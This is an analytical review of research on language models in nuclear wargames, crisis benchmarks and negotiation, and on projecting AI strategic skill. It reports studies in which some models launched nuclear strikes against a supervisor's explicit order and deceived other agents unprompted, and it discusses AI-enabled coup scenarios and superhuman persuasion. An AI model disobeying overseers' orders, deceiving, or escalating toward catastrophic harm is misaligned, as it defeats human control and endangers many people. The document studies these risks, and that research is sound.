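If a war is four times as bad as losing the territory, escalating makes sense when the other side yields more than 75% of the time. If it is 100 times as bad, the threshold rises to 99%. Two models that reason equally well and agree on how likely the other side is to yield will therefore choose differently if they weigh a war differently, so an escalation rate measures disposition rather than skill. Researchers can instead mark a model's forecast of the other side's next move as right or wrong, but few of these studies ask for one.

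### The first wargames

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, tested five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 Chat. Eight agents each played a nation with its own history and chose from 27 actions over 14 simulated days, while another language model described the consequences. Simulations began either at peace or with an invasion or cyberattack. Every model escalated at first, even from a peaceful start. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, and nuclear strikes were rare. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), which reviews the experiment, none of the models de-escalated over a simulation and their escalation followed no predictable pattern. Part of the escalation may come from the design, because nations that start at peace have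 little room to de-escalate.

In the same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. In Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) quotes the original, weaker wording, which is that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and change with the scenario. The difference in aggression doesn't show whether the models or the experts would have handled a real crisis better.

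In *Nuclear Deployed* (2025), Xu and colleagues tested 12 models, including the chat model GPT-4o and the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini, in 14,400 simulations. Some models took catastrophic actions and deceived others without being told to. *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025), a survey, reports that stronger reasoning often increased these risks. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) makes the weaker claim that better reasoning did not reduce them.

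Some models in that study also launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's command. This is easier to judge than an escalation rate because the order defines what the model should do in the simulation, so launching anyway is a failure to follow instructions, however the model weighs the harms of war. Reasoning models followed instructions better in chess, but most failures there were formatting errors, and a model that formats its moves correctly may still disobey an order.

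### Three models in a nuclear tournament

Payne's tournament, published in February 2026, pitted GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another as leaders of two fictional superpowers. State Alpha had 1,944 nuclear warheads and 16 army divisions, while State Beta had 347 warheads and 140 divisions. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. Nine games had no set deadline and could last up to 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of between 12 and 20 turns.

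Every turn has three phases:

1. **Reflection.** The model assesses the situation, how well the opponent's actions have matched its words, and its own ability to predict.
2. **Forecast.** It names the action it expects from the opponent and says how confident it is.
3. **Decision.** It announces an intention, then separately chooses its real action, which may be different. It also has to explain how the action fits the forecast.

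Both sides go through all three phases before the software reveals either side's move. The side whose action was higher on the ladder then gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of 5 points wins the game outright. Nuclear-level actions carry a 5% to 15% risk of an accident that pushes the action up by one to three rungs. Only the side that had the accident knows that the increase was unintended.

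Commentators quote this study's 95% figure sometimes for nuclear signaling and sometimes for nuclear use, and Payne reports it for both. Both sides made nuclear signals in 20 of the 21 games, and only one side did in the remaining game. In 20 games, at least one side also took an action valued at 450 or more, which Payne counts as tactical nuclear use. This second count may be too high, because two of the rungs above 450 are threats to attack cities rather than strikes. Payne notes that models made such threats three times before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

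Counting the games in which these actions occurred also makes them look more common than they were. The paper lists 28 actions at 450 or above that were followed by another turn. Even if both sides had also taken such an action in the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 out of about 660 moves. So between 4% and 11% of moves were at this level.

Full strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, after choosing the actions valued at 725 and 950. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder, and the mildest action they took, returning to the start line, made up 6.9% of moves. The rules make the absence of concessions, which Payne finds "somewhat alarming", less surprising. A concession loses territory to any opponent that doesn't concede as much, and territory decides who wins. The models also saw the results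 of every earlier turn, so they could learn during a game that the higher action gained territory.

Nuclear threats and strikes seldom made opponents back down. Opponents moved down the escalation ladder after 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions. For actions at 450 or above on the ladder, the paper gives 18% in one place and 14% in another. If every refusal led to war, a 25% chance of success would justify escalation only if a state considered losing the dispute at least three quarters as bad as the war.

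#### The reversal under deadlines

The win rates in the table leave out games in which a model played itself.

| | Won without a deadline | Won with a deadline | Average action without a deadline | Average action with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 183 | 180 |

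Claude's win rate was two thirds lower in games with a deadline than in games without one, although its own behavior hardly changed. The drop came mostly from a change in GPT-5.2, which lost all three of its games against Claude without a deadline but won all three with one. Against Gemini, Claude's record slipped only from 3–0 to 2–1.

GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline but won most games with one, without any new training. The rules reward choosing high rungs on the escalation ladder, and GPT-5.2 kept to low ones unless it faced a deadline. In one game over mining rights, it was behind on the last turn and reasoned that the alternative to nuclear use was "certain strategic defeat". It chose a limited nuclear strike and won. Its win rate without deadlines therefore understated how well it could play. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, kept cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma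 when Payne and Alloui-Cros made the matches very short, but the two games are too different to show that OpenAI's models have become more responsive to time pressure.

The deadline may not be the cause. The four scenarios with deadlines also raised the stakes. In one, both leaders were told that whoever struck first would probably survive, and in another that all options must be considered to prevent the destruction of the regime. In the mining scenario, they were told outright that the side holding more territory on turn 15 would win everything. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the rest of the scenarios. The sample is also small. If the type of scenario made no difference, a swing as large as Claude's or GPT-5.2's, in either direction, would still occur by chance about 6% of the time.

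#### Forecasting the opponent

The forecasts are the closest thing to a competence score in these studies. Payne compared each forecast with the opponent's actual move, using the ladder's values.

| | Forecasts | Average error in points | Average of actual minus forecast | Within 50 points | Too low by 200 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | about 190 | 85 | −6 | 66% | 6% |
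| GPT-5.2 | about 280 | 97 | +43 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | about 180 | 149 | −55 | 51% | 8% |

Claude Sonnet 4 made the most accurate forecasts and showed almost no overall bias. GPT-5.2 tended to predict more restraint than its opponents showed, and Gemini predicted more aggression. The models rank in the same order by forecast accuracy as by total wins, but three models are too few to show that better forecasts lead to more wins. Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, was the oldest of the three, so the table gives no evidence that newer models forecast better.

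The scale distorts the comparison because its rungs are unevenly spaced. If a model forecasts a formal protest and the opponent sends troops across the border, the forecast is off by 47 points, which counts as accurate. But a forecast of an expanded nuclear campaign is off by 125 points if the opponent makes a strategic nuclear threat, which is the next rung up. Models that played in more violent games therefore tend to have larger errors.

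The models' forecast accuracy also depended on their opponents. About 80 of GPT-5.2's forecasts come from its 40-turn game against itself, in which neither side went beyond nuclear signaling, so large errors were unlikely. A fair ranking would have all models forecast the same opponents and would compare their accuracy with that of a simple rule, such as expecting the opponent to repeat its last move. Payne has put the full results online, so others could calculate how accurate that rule would have been.

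Average errors also don't show which few mistakes decided games. In one game, with one turn left before the deadline, Claude was about a point short of outright victory and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weak resolve. It forecast a nuclear demonstration, valued at 250, but GPT-5.2 made a strategic nuclear threat, valued at 850, and won. Gemini made a similar mistake in another game, forecasting restraint even though it had noted that GPT-5.2's empty warnings might be hiding preparations for a real strike. Claude had also described the danger before making its forecast.

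Payne found that Claude's opponents also failed to adapt to its record, even though the software showed them its announcements and actions from the last five turns. At the low end of the ladder, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time. It went further than announced in 70% of its mid-level actions and 60% of its highest-level actions.

### The same question asked five times

In August 2026, researchers at Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, described a much larger test that has no opponents or turns. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tests eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with multiple-choice questions about 151 scenarios. In about half of the scenarios, states are in a crisis and the model recommends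 no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. The others cover arms control, stopping another state's nuclear program and whether to build nuclear weapons. Varying the country and the wording produced 9,514 prompts, and each model answered every prompt five times, with the options in a new random order each time.

Models gave five identical answers to only 43% of the crisis prompts. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), the public release of the benchmark on 3 December, gives the same figure. Models were more consistent on other topics, giving five identical answers to 65% of the arms control prompts, 63% of those about another state's program and 99% of those about building weapons, which nearly every answer rejected.

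The 43% figure for identical answers in all five runs may make the models seem less consistent than they were. A model that gives its preferred answer 85% of the time on every question would give it in all five runs on only 44% of questions. But such a model would also give the same answer in at least four of the five runs on 84% of questions, and the actual figure was 67%. The models were therefore quite settled on some questions and close to undecided on others. For 24% of the crisis prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

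The share of crisis prompts that a model answered consistently ranged from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Advice is less reliable when it changes each time the model is asked, but a model can also give the same bad advice every time. Gemini, the most consistent model, also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers. Randomness is sometimes good strategy, as in poker, but these models were asked for a recommendation and had no opponent to keep guessing.

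The share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 to 23% for GLM-4.7. Nearly all were threats. The country being advised affected this rate more than added pressure in the prompt did. Models chose a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea, compared with 10% when advising the United States. Adding sentences that said the state's survival was at risk and a nuclear strike was possible raised the rate significantly in only three models, by at most 8 points.

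Jensen and colleagues don't treat the differences between countries as errors, because some states threaten early nuclear use as part of their strategy. They also had no human answers for comparison. In a small rerun that added a "none of the above" option, models chose it in 19% of crisis answers and 39% of the others. When they did, they usually combined listed options or attached conditions to one, so the fixed list had made some answers look more clear-cut than they were.

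### Agreement with human players

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., March 2026) compared six models with groups of students, rather than experts, at US universities. The students had played four simulations, about the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and an American wildfire. In each round, each group represented a country or organization and chose one economic, one security and one political action. The study measured how often the models made the same choices as the students when given the same briefings and options.

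| Share of choices that matched the students' | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral 3 | 48% | 16% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32% | 27% |
| Grok 4.1 | 25% | 23% |

Each choice had between three and six options, so a player choosing at random would match the students between 17% and 33% of the time. In round 2, no model did better than that. Solopova and colleagues suggest that the models and students started from similar rules of thumb and then responded differently as events unfolded. The round 2 average also excludes the wildfire simulation, which had the highest agreement but only one round. Excluding it would have lowered the average even if the models had matched the students equally well in both rounds of the other simulations.

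All six models chose more severe actions in round 2, as the students did to some extent. Yet the models justified their choices mostly in terms of stability, cooperation and avoiding risk. A model's stated reasons are therefore a poor guide to how far it will escalate.

### Why models escalate

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute the escalation to the models' training data. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about ending a nuclear war early or accepting defeat. Governments' public statements overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence works only if adversaries believe the threat. Officials voice their doubts in private, so those doubts don't enter the training data. Panda and Reddie consider this explanation plausible but have not tested it.

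Some results fit the idea that models' choices reflect their training text. When Jensen and colleagues asked models to advise China in the small rerun, a quarter of the answers mentioned China's policy of never using nuclear weapons first, which the models must have learned from text. They also cite Touchent's finding that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English. This could be because Japanese writing treats nuclear weapons differently, though changing the language may affect a model in other ways. But the same training text also has to account for GPT-5.2's restraint in games without a deadline. Training text may determine which responses come readily to a model, but something in the scenario must also affect which of them it gives.

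League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, argue that escalation comes from the goal the game sets. They had models play two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, in a border dispute. In the first case, the players set their own aims and avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red received tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, without demonstrations. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game ended in nuclear use.

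They ran each case only a few times and say that so few runs can't show which of the two explanations is right. If "a few" means three, comparing the second case with the third involves only three runs of each, and chance alone would produce a perfect split, in either direction, 10% of the time. Their games also differed from Payne's in a second way, since players described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list, and a list that includes nuclear strikes may itself lead players to consider them.

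Payne's tournament partly supports League and Dawson's idea. GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive in the scenarios with deadlines, where territory at the deadline decided the winner. But the scenarios without a deadline named no condition for winning, and eight of the nine games played in them also reached the level Payne counts as tactical nuclear use. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself. Those eight games are only weak evidence against the idea, because the design cast one side as an aggressor pressing for advantage and included a warning that backing down would look weak.

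Payne also hypothesizes that training on human feedback made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, because raters preferred harmless answers, and that a looming defeat could overcome this reluctance. Panda and Reddie describe him as hypothesizing that such training produces escalation, which is nearly the opposite. Payne can't test his hypothesis from outside OpenAI because he has no version of GPT-5.2 without that training.

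These explanations are compatible. Training could give a model its inclinations, and the goal and rules could determine which ones it acts on. An experiment could separate the effect of the goal from that of the list of actions by running the same models dozens of times through each of four versions of the same crisis, with a stated goal, a list of actions, both, or neither. It could also test a goal such as avoiding nuclear war above all else. If models pursued that goal as readily as victory, this would be evidence that their escalation in other games was due more to the instructions than to the models' own inclinations.

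### Use in military planning

Payne sees simulations like his as a powerful tool for exploring how crises unfold, provided researchers first establish where models reason like people and where they don't. Panda and Reddie reject such simulations as a substitute for human wargames, calling the substitution a "category error". Analysts use wargames to study how officers and officials judge a situation under pressure, and a game between two language models has no human players. Panda and Reddie would use models to write scenarios, help players think through an adversary's likely responses, and sort the notes afterwards.

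Their objection is strong when a planner wants to know what a foreign government would do, especially given the models' failure to match even students beyond the first round. It is weaker when the planner wants to know how a model would behave as an adviser, because only tests on models can show that. But Fujimoto and Benz point out that while inspectors of nuclear treaties can rely on physical measurements, such as the neutrons a warhead gives off, no comparable method can establish in advance that an AI system will not do harm.

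### Comparing one generation with another

GPT-5.2 took part in both Payne's tournament and the CSIS benchmark. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 64% of its appearances in the tournament, but recommended nuclear use less than 2% of the time in the benchmark. Since the model was the same, the difference must come largely from the tests. Claude Sonnet 4 reached the tactical nuclear level in 86% of its tournament appearances, and its successor, Sonnet 4.5, never recommended nuclear use in the benchmark. Because each took a different test, this gap is weak evidence that Anthropic made its model more restrained.

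Part of the difference between Payne's figures and the benchmark's comes from how uses of nuclear weapons are counted. Counting by game gives a higher rate than counting by turn. A model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them in about a third of 20-turn games. Payne's figures also include threats against cities, which the benchmark counts separately. The benchmark has no opponent whose escalation a model might respond to, and no territory to win.

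| | Most recent models | What the researchers counted | Humans for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | GPT-4, Claude 2 | Actions over 14 simulated days | None |
| Payne | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash | Highest action in a game, wins, forecasting errors | None |
| Solopova and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 | Matching choices in one or two rounds | Students |
| Jensen and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 | Single answers to multiple-choice questions | None |

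These studies can't establish a trend from GPT-4 in 2024 to GPT-5.2 in 2026, because the models, the actions and the units all changed together. *Nuclear Deployed* comes closest to a comparison across generations, since it tested chat and reasoning models in the same simulations. It suggests that reasoning training did not make models safer in a crisis, but it doesn't measure whether they became better strategists.

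Researchers could make better comparisons with existing material. Rivera and colleagues, Payne, and Jensen and colleagues have all released their data, and the first two have also released their code. Researchers could run several successive models from one developer through the same scenarios, as Payne proposes. Changes in the escalation rate would then show whether the developer's models had become more or less aggressive. Tracking changes in skill would require other measures, such as forecasting errors against a fixed set of opponents, success at an objective stated in advance, and obedience to an explicit order. Researchers would also need to run each prompt many times. When models change their own answers on more than half of the crisis questions, single runs of an old and a new model would often differ even if the two models were identical.

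## Projecting the trend to superhuman advisers

A superhuman adviser would be a system that reliably gives better strategic advice than the best human strategists. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that senior officials in a government or an AI company could gain exclusive access to superhuman abilities in strategic planning, persuasion, weapons development and cyberattack, and use them to build up power until they can stage a coup. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) describe a related risk from persuasion alone, which is that influence could flow to whoever can use the most capable systems, or to the companies that control them.

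Davidson and colleagues reason from AI that is more capable than people in general, and their claim doesn't depend on scores in games or negotiations. Anyone who wants to support it by extending those scores into the future has to assume that:

- scores from different model generations lie on one scale;
- the gains are in judgment;
- the pace will hold;
- the scale extends past the best humans;
- a system that plays well also advises well.

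### How the choice of metric shapes a projection

A win rate can't show further improvement once a model wins every game, as o3 did against a random mover in 2025. An Elo rating has no upper limit, so it can keep rising. The table follows an imaginary model that starts at 400, the rating of a random mover on the Lichess-based list, and gains exactly 300 points a year.

| Year | Rating | Expected score against an opponent rated 400 | Expected score against an opponent rated 2000 |
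|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 50% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 700 | 85% | 0.06% |
| 2 | 1000 | 97% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 1300 | 99.4% | 1.7% |
| 4 | 1600 | 99.9% | 9% |
| 5 | 1900 | 99.98% | 36% |

The model improves at the same speed throughout, but its progress against the weak opponent seems to stall after the second year, while its score against the strong one barely changes for three years and then rises sharply. A projection from either column would be wrong.

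Elo ratings avoid this problem only if the test includes opponents that can still beat or draw with the model. *LLM Chess Leaderboard*, the public ranking that goes with *LLM CHESS*, leaves the rating blank for a model that has won or lost all its games. If a model has won every game, a higher rating always fits the results better, so there is no best estimate. Thirty wins out of 30 show only that a model is probably at least 390 points stronger than its opponent.

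The speed of improvement matters as much to the projection as the metric. For example, a model rated 750, close to the estimate for o3 in *LLM CHESS*, would have to gain 2,050 points to reach 2800, roughly the level of the world's best players. That would take about seven years at 300 points a year, or about three and a half at 600.

Measured rates from the Lichess-based list can replace these invented ones. Gemini 4 Carbon's converted rating is about 2130, which is 670 points short of 2800. The table assumes that a one-point gain on the list equals a one-point gain in converted rating.

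| Starting point | Average gain per year up to Gemini 4 Carbon | Years from Carbon to 2800 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2022 | 690 | 1.0 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, September 2023 | 190 | 3.5 |
| o3, April 2025 | 570 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (high effort), November 2025 | 280 | 2.4 |

Even with one harness and one list, changing the starting point moves the projected date by two and a half years. The uncertainty in Carbon's rating, which is based on only 13 games, moves it more. If Carbon's true rating is at the bottom of its 95% interval, the best rating rose by only 75 points in the past year, and reaching 2800 at that rate would take almost 12 years. If it is at the top, the best rating rose by 486 points, and reaching 2800 would take less than a year.

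Charts of progress often show only the best model so far. The website *LLM Chess Ratings Over Time*, for example, draws a line through the strongest model released up to each date. This line can never fall, so it would hide the 700-point drop from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5. Hiding the drop is reasonable if users can go back to the older model, but they often can't once the developer has retired it. Luck can also push the line up, because a model that happens to do well in a few games can set a new record, while one that happens to do badly leaves the line unchanged.

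### Putting all generations on one scale

Combining results from different tests can show progress that never happened. A chart that took o3's rating from *LLM CHESS* and Carbon's from the Lichess-based list would show a gain of about 940 points a year, compared with 570 when both ratings come from the list.

Other sources disagree about newer models too. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists Gemini 3 Pro at 1810 on one chess leaderboard, while the Lichess-based list has it at 1963 with high effort and 623 with medium. *ChessArena* (2026), in which 13 models played more than 800 games, found none that could beat Maia-1100, which plays at the level of a human amateur.

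The most developed attempt at a common scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, it combines results from 59 benchmarks for 264 models. Few models have taken all the tests, but many have taken some of the same ones, and these overlaps allow Epoch AI to estimate the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together. For a related index of mathematical ability, it gives the probability that a model answers a question correctly as

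$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ is the question's difficulty and $a$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. This is the Elo formula with a question in place of an opponent. Setting $b$ to an opponent's rating and $a$ to 0.00576 makes the two identical. The index can therefore keep rising after individual benchmarks reach 100%, as long as harder ones replace them. Its units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

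The index also has problems with comparability. For each benchmark, it uses the highest score a model achieved at any setting. Five of the 13 models that have set records since September 2024 were OpenAI's "Pro" versions, which use more computing for each answer. The index rose by 8.7 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, and by 11.7 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro, which was released on the same day as GPT-5.5. Some of the trend at the frontier comes from using more computing for each answer. Epoch AI's *FAQ* also acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, which makes some models look more capable than they are.

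#### Does the index track strategic skill?

The 59 benchmarks mostly cover mathematics, programming, science and office work. They include Epoch AI's chess puzzles and a few other game tests, but not TERMS-Bench or any of the crisis simulations. The next table shows Epoch AI's index values alongside the chess ratings from the Lichess-based list and the overall shares of surplus in TERMS-Bench.

| | Capabilities index | Chess rating, high effort | Share of surplus |
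|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 150.9 | – | 68.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 1963 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | 1072 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | – | 63.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | – | 69.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 155.9 | – | 66.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | – | 53.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 378 | 60.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 1587 | – |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 have almost the same index value but are nearly 900 points apart in chess. GPT-5.5 has a much higher index value than either but does far worse in chess. In negotiation, the two models with the highest index values got the smallest shares, while GLM-5.1, which has the lowest index value of the six models, got the second-largest share.

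Over longer periods the measures do move together. GPT-4o mini, with an index value of 126.9, won only 18.9% of the surplus, and models scoring 25 or 30 points higher have bargained much better. A gain of 2 or 3 points does not reliably predict whether a new model will bargain better than the last. The sample is also small, at six models, and differences of about a point are within the index's margin of error.

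### Gains in judgment and gains that run out

A projection should include only improvements that can continue. Much of the early rise in chess ratings came from obeying the rules better, and the leading models have almost no room left to improve at that. The rise of 690 points a year since GPT-3.5 Turbo therefore overstates how fast judgment improved, and extending it gives too early a date for a model to reach 2800.

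Negotiation scores have a similar limit. Several models already close almost every deal that could benefit both sides, so further gains have to come from better terms. Direct training on bargaining can produce a large gain, but only once. Changes in how often models escalate in a crisis don't belong in a projection of skill, because they reflect disposition.

Judgment may also improve less in unfamiliar situations, as Lee and Kader's altered guessing games suggest. Leaders most need advice in crises that differ from past ones.

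### Will the pace hold?

The capabilities index provides the best evidence for steady progress. Its highest score has risen in nearly a straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. But a forecast that extended the trend before then would have been much too low. Models without reasoning gained about 6 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. Extending that line to June 2026 gives about 144, almost 19 points below the 162.5 that Claude Fable 5 scored that month. That gap is nearly as large as the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

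That record counts against confident scepticism, but it also shows that a change in training methods can break a trend. If reasoning training more than doubled the pace of improvement, that pace could fall again once developers have used up the easiest gains from it, or rise with the next method.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve on four measures of progress. The researchers fitted each curve to earlier data and checked how well it predicted later models. On three measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. Several curves that bend upwards did almost as well, so the data don't determine the exact rate of growth. The main test covered predictions six months ahead and the others at most 12 months, so a projection of three or seven years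 goes far beyond the range tested.

The three measures on which progress sped up depend heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and developers can train models directly. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks in which models get only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, although it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. A program can also easily score chess and bargaining over a price, but not foreign policy.

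Tests of strategy also cover too few generations to establish a pace. Some, such as the Diplomacy comparison, include only one model and its successor. A straight line fits two results exactly, so there is no scatter from which to estimate a projection's error. Even with 13 record-setting models, the uncertainty in Epoch AI's projection is considerable. Its trend for the capabilities index reaches 170 on 1 January 2027, with a 90% interval from 166 to 176. That interval spans almost nine months of progress, for a date less than seven months after the last model in the fit.

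No published forecast seems to address strategic skill. Epoch AI's projection of its index is the closest substitute, but it can't be used to predict improvements in negotiation or crisis advice, because the index only loosely tracks even chess ratings. Epoch AI called its projection of an earlier version of the index a "naive forecast".

### Measuring beyond the best humans

A test can measure superhuman skill only if its scale continues above the best human score. Chess ratings meet this condition because engines far stronger than any person can serve as opponents. In that narrow field, superhuman advisers have existed for decades, and anyone can consult one for free. The share of surplus won in a negotiation could also exceed the human level, although that level is unknown on TERMS-Bench because no human professionals have taken it. A test that scores agreement with human players can't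 measure skill beyond theirs.

Few tests include strong human players. Five people attempted Epoch AI's chess puzzles. The highest-rated, at 2400, solved 75%, as did a player rated 2035, while one rated 2265 solved half. A model that solved 90% would have beaten all five, but that result wouldn't show how it compares with a world champion. The capabilities index includes no human scores, so no value on it marks where superhuman ability begins.

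#### What self-play achieved

Programs that learned by playing against themselves are the clearest precedent for surpassing human experts. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which learned from human games and then from games against itself, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. Its successor AlphaZero started with only the rules and surpassed the best existing programs in chess and Go. In 2017, Carnegie Mellon University's Libratus beat four leading professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em poker across 120,000 hands.

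AlphaZero improves in a loop. A neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search program uses these to explore possible continuations. The network then learns to predict the moves the search preferred and the final result of the game. A better network makes the next search stronger, and the opponent improves at the same rate because it is the same program. AlphaZero doesn't need human examples, so human skill doesn't limit how good it can get.

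Poker programs such as Libratus use a different method, because the best strategy in poker is partly random. After a simulated hand, the program calculates its regret for each option, meaning how much more it would have won by choosing that option. In a common version, it then plays each option in proportion to its accumulated positive regret. If raising has a total regret of 30, calling 10 and folding −20, the program raises 75% of the time, calls 25% and never folds. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, its average strategy approaches a Nash equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can beat on average.

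These methods need a fast and exact simulator, and they work best when two players have completely opposed interests. Bargaining does not meet the second condition. Suppose a buyer and seller each claim a share of a surplus of 40 and get nothing if the claims exceed the total. Equal claims of 20 are an equilibrium, but so are claims of 36 and 4, because neither side can gain by changing its claim alone. Two copies of a program could train together until they always agree on 36 and 4, then fail with a person who refuses such a deal. Self-play could still produce excellent negotiators if developers added realistic partners, but making those partners realistic would require data about people, which AlphaZero did not need.

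#### Out-arguing debate champions

Persuasion is a better precedent for advice than Go is, because it takes place in ordinary language and involves other people's beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues, who first published their results in June 2026, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on a British policy issue from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a human or an AI persuader. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The effects below are relative to a chat about a non-political topic.

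| Human persuaders | Shift in attitudes, in points | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. No human persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI average. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, while professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

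This is the most important result in favour of projection because it compares AI directly with some of the best humans on a social task without a fixed set of legal moves. It also departs from earlier results, in which AI systems were on average no more persuasive than people and a specialised debating system could not match professional debaters.

However, the advantage came mostly from speed and volume. The models wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed a group of AI persuaders to human speed and shortened their messages, the AI's lead over coached debaters disappeared. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number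 of accurate claims explained less.

Matching elite debaters at human speed is still impressive, but the AI's lead over them is not evidence of better judgment about what to say. In other work, producing good material quickly might be just what an adviser needs. The effects also faded among participants surveyed again five to ten months later, from 12.9 points to 1.9 for the AI and from 7.3 to 0.4 for human persuaders. Unlike a rival government or an experienced negotiator, the participants had no competing goal. Hackenburg and colleagues say that negotiators, salespeople or politicians might do better against AI than the people they tested.

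### Political goals are slow to resolve and hard to score

Liu and colleagues needed about 30,700 simulated negotiations to train their buyer. At one real negotiation a week, that many would take about 590 years. A political strategy may take years to succeed or fail, and nobody can replay the same crisis with different advice to find out which advice was better. Developers can train on simulated politics instead, but the model learns what the designers believe about politics, including their mistakes.

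Slow results make it equally hard to establish that an adviser is superhuman. Suppose human advice succeeds half the time and a model's advice succeeds 60% of the time. That improvement would be valuable, but by the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 200 comparable decisions to have a good chance of detecting it. A government that faced four such decisions a year would need 50 years, and the developer would have replaced the model many times by then.

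Some parts of an adviser's job produce faster feedback. Developers could train and test models on forecasting whether a parliament will pass a bill or a rival will move its troops, since the outcomes are clear within weeks or months. Good forecasts would help an adviser, but they don't determine which risks are worth taking. If political skill consists mostly of tasks with fast feedback, the difficulty of scoring whole strategies will slow progress less than it now appears.

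### From strong player to strong adviser

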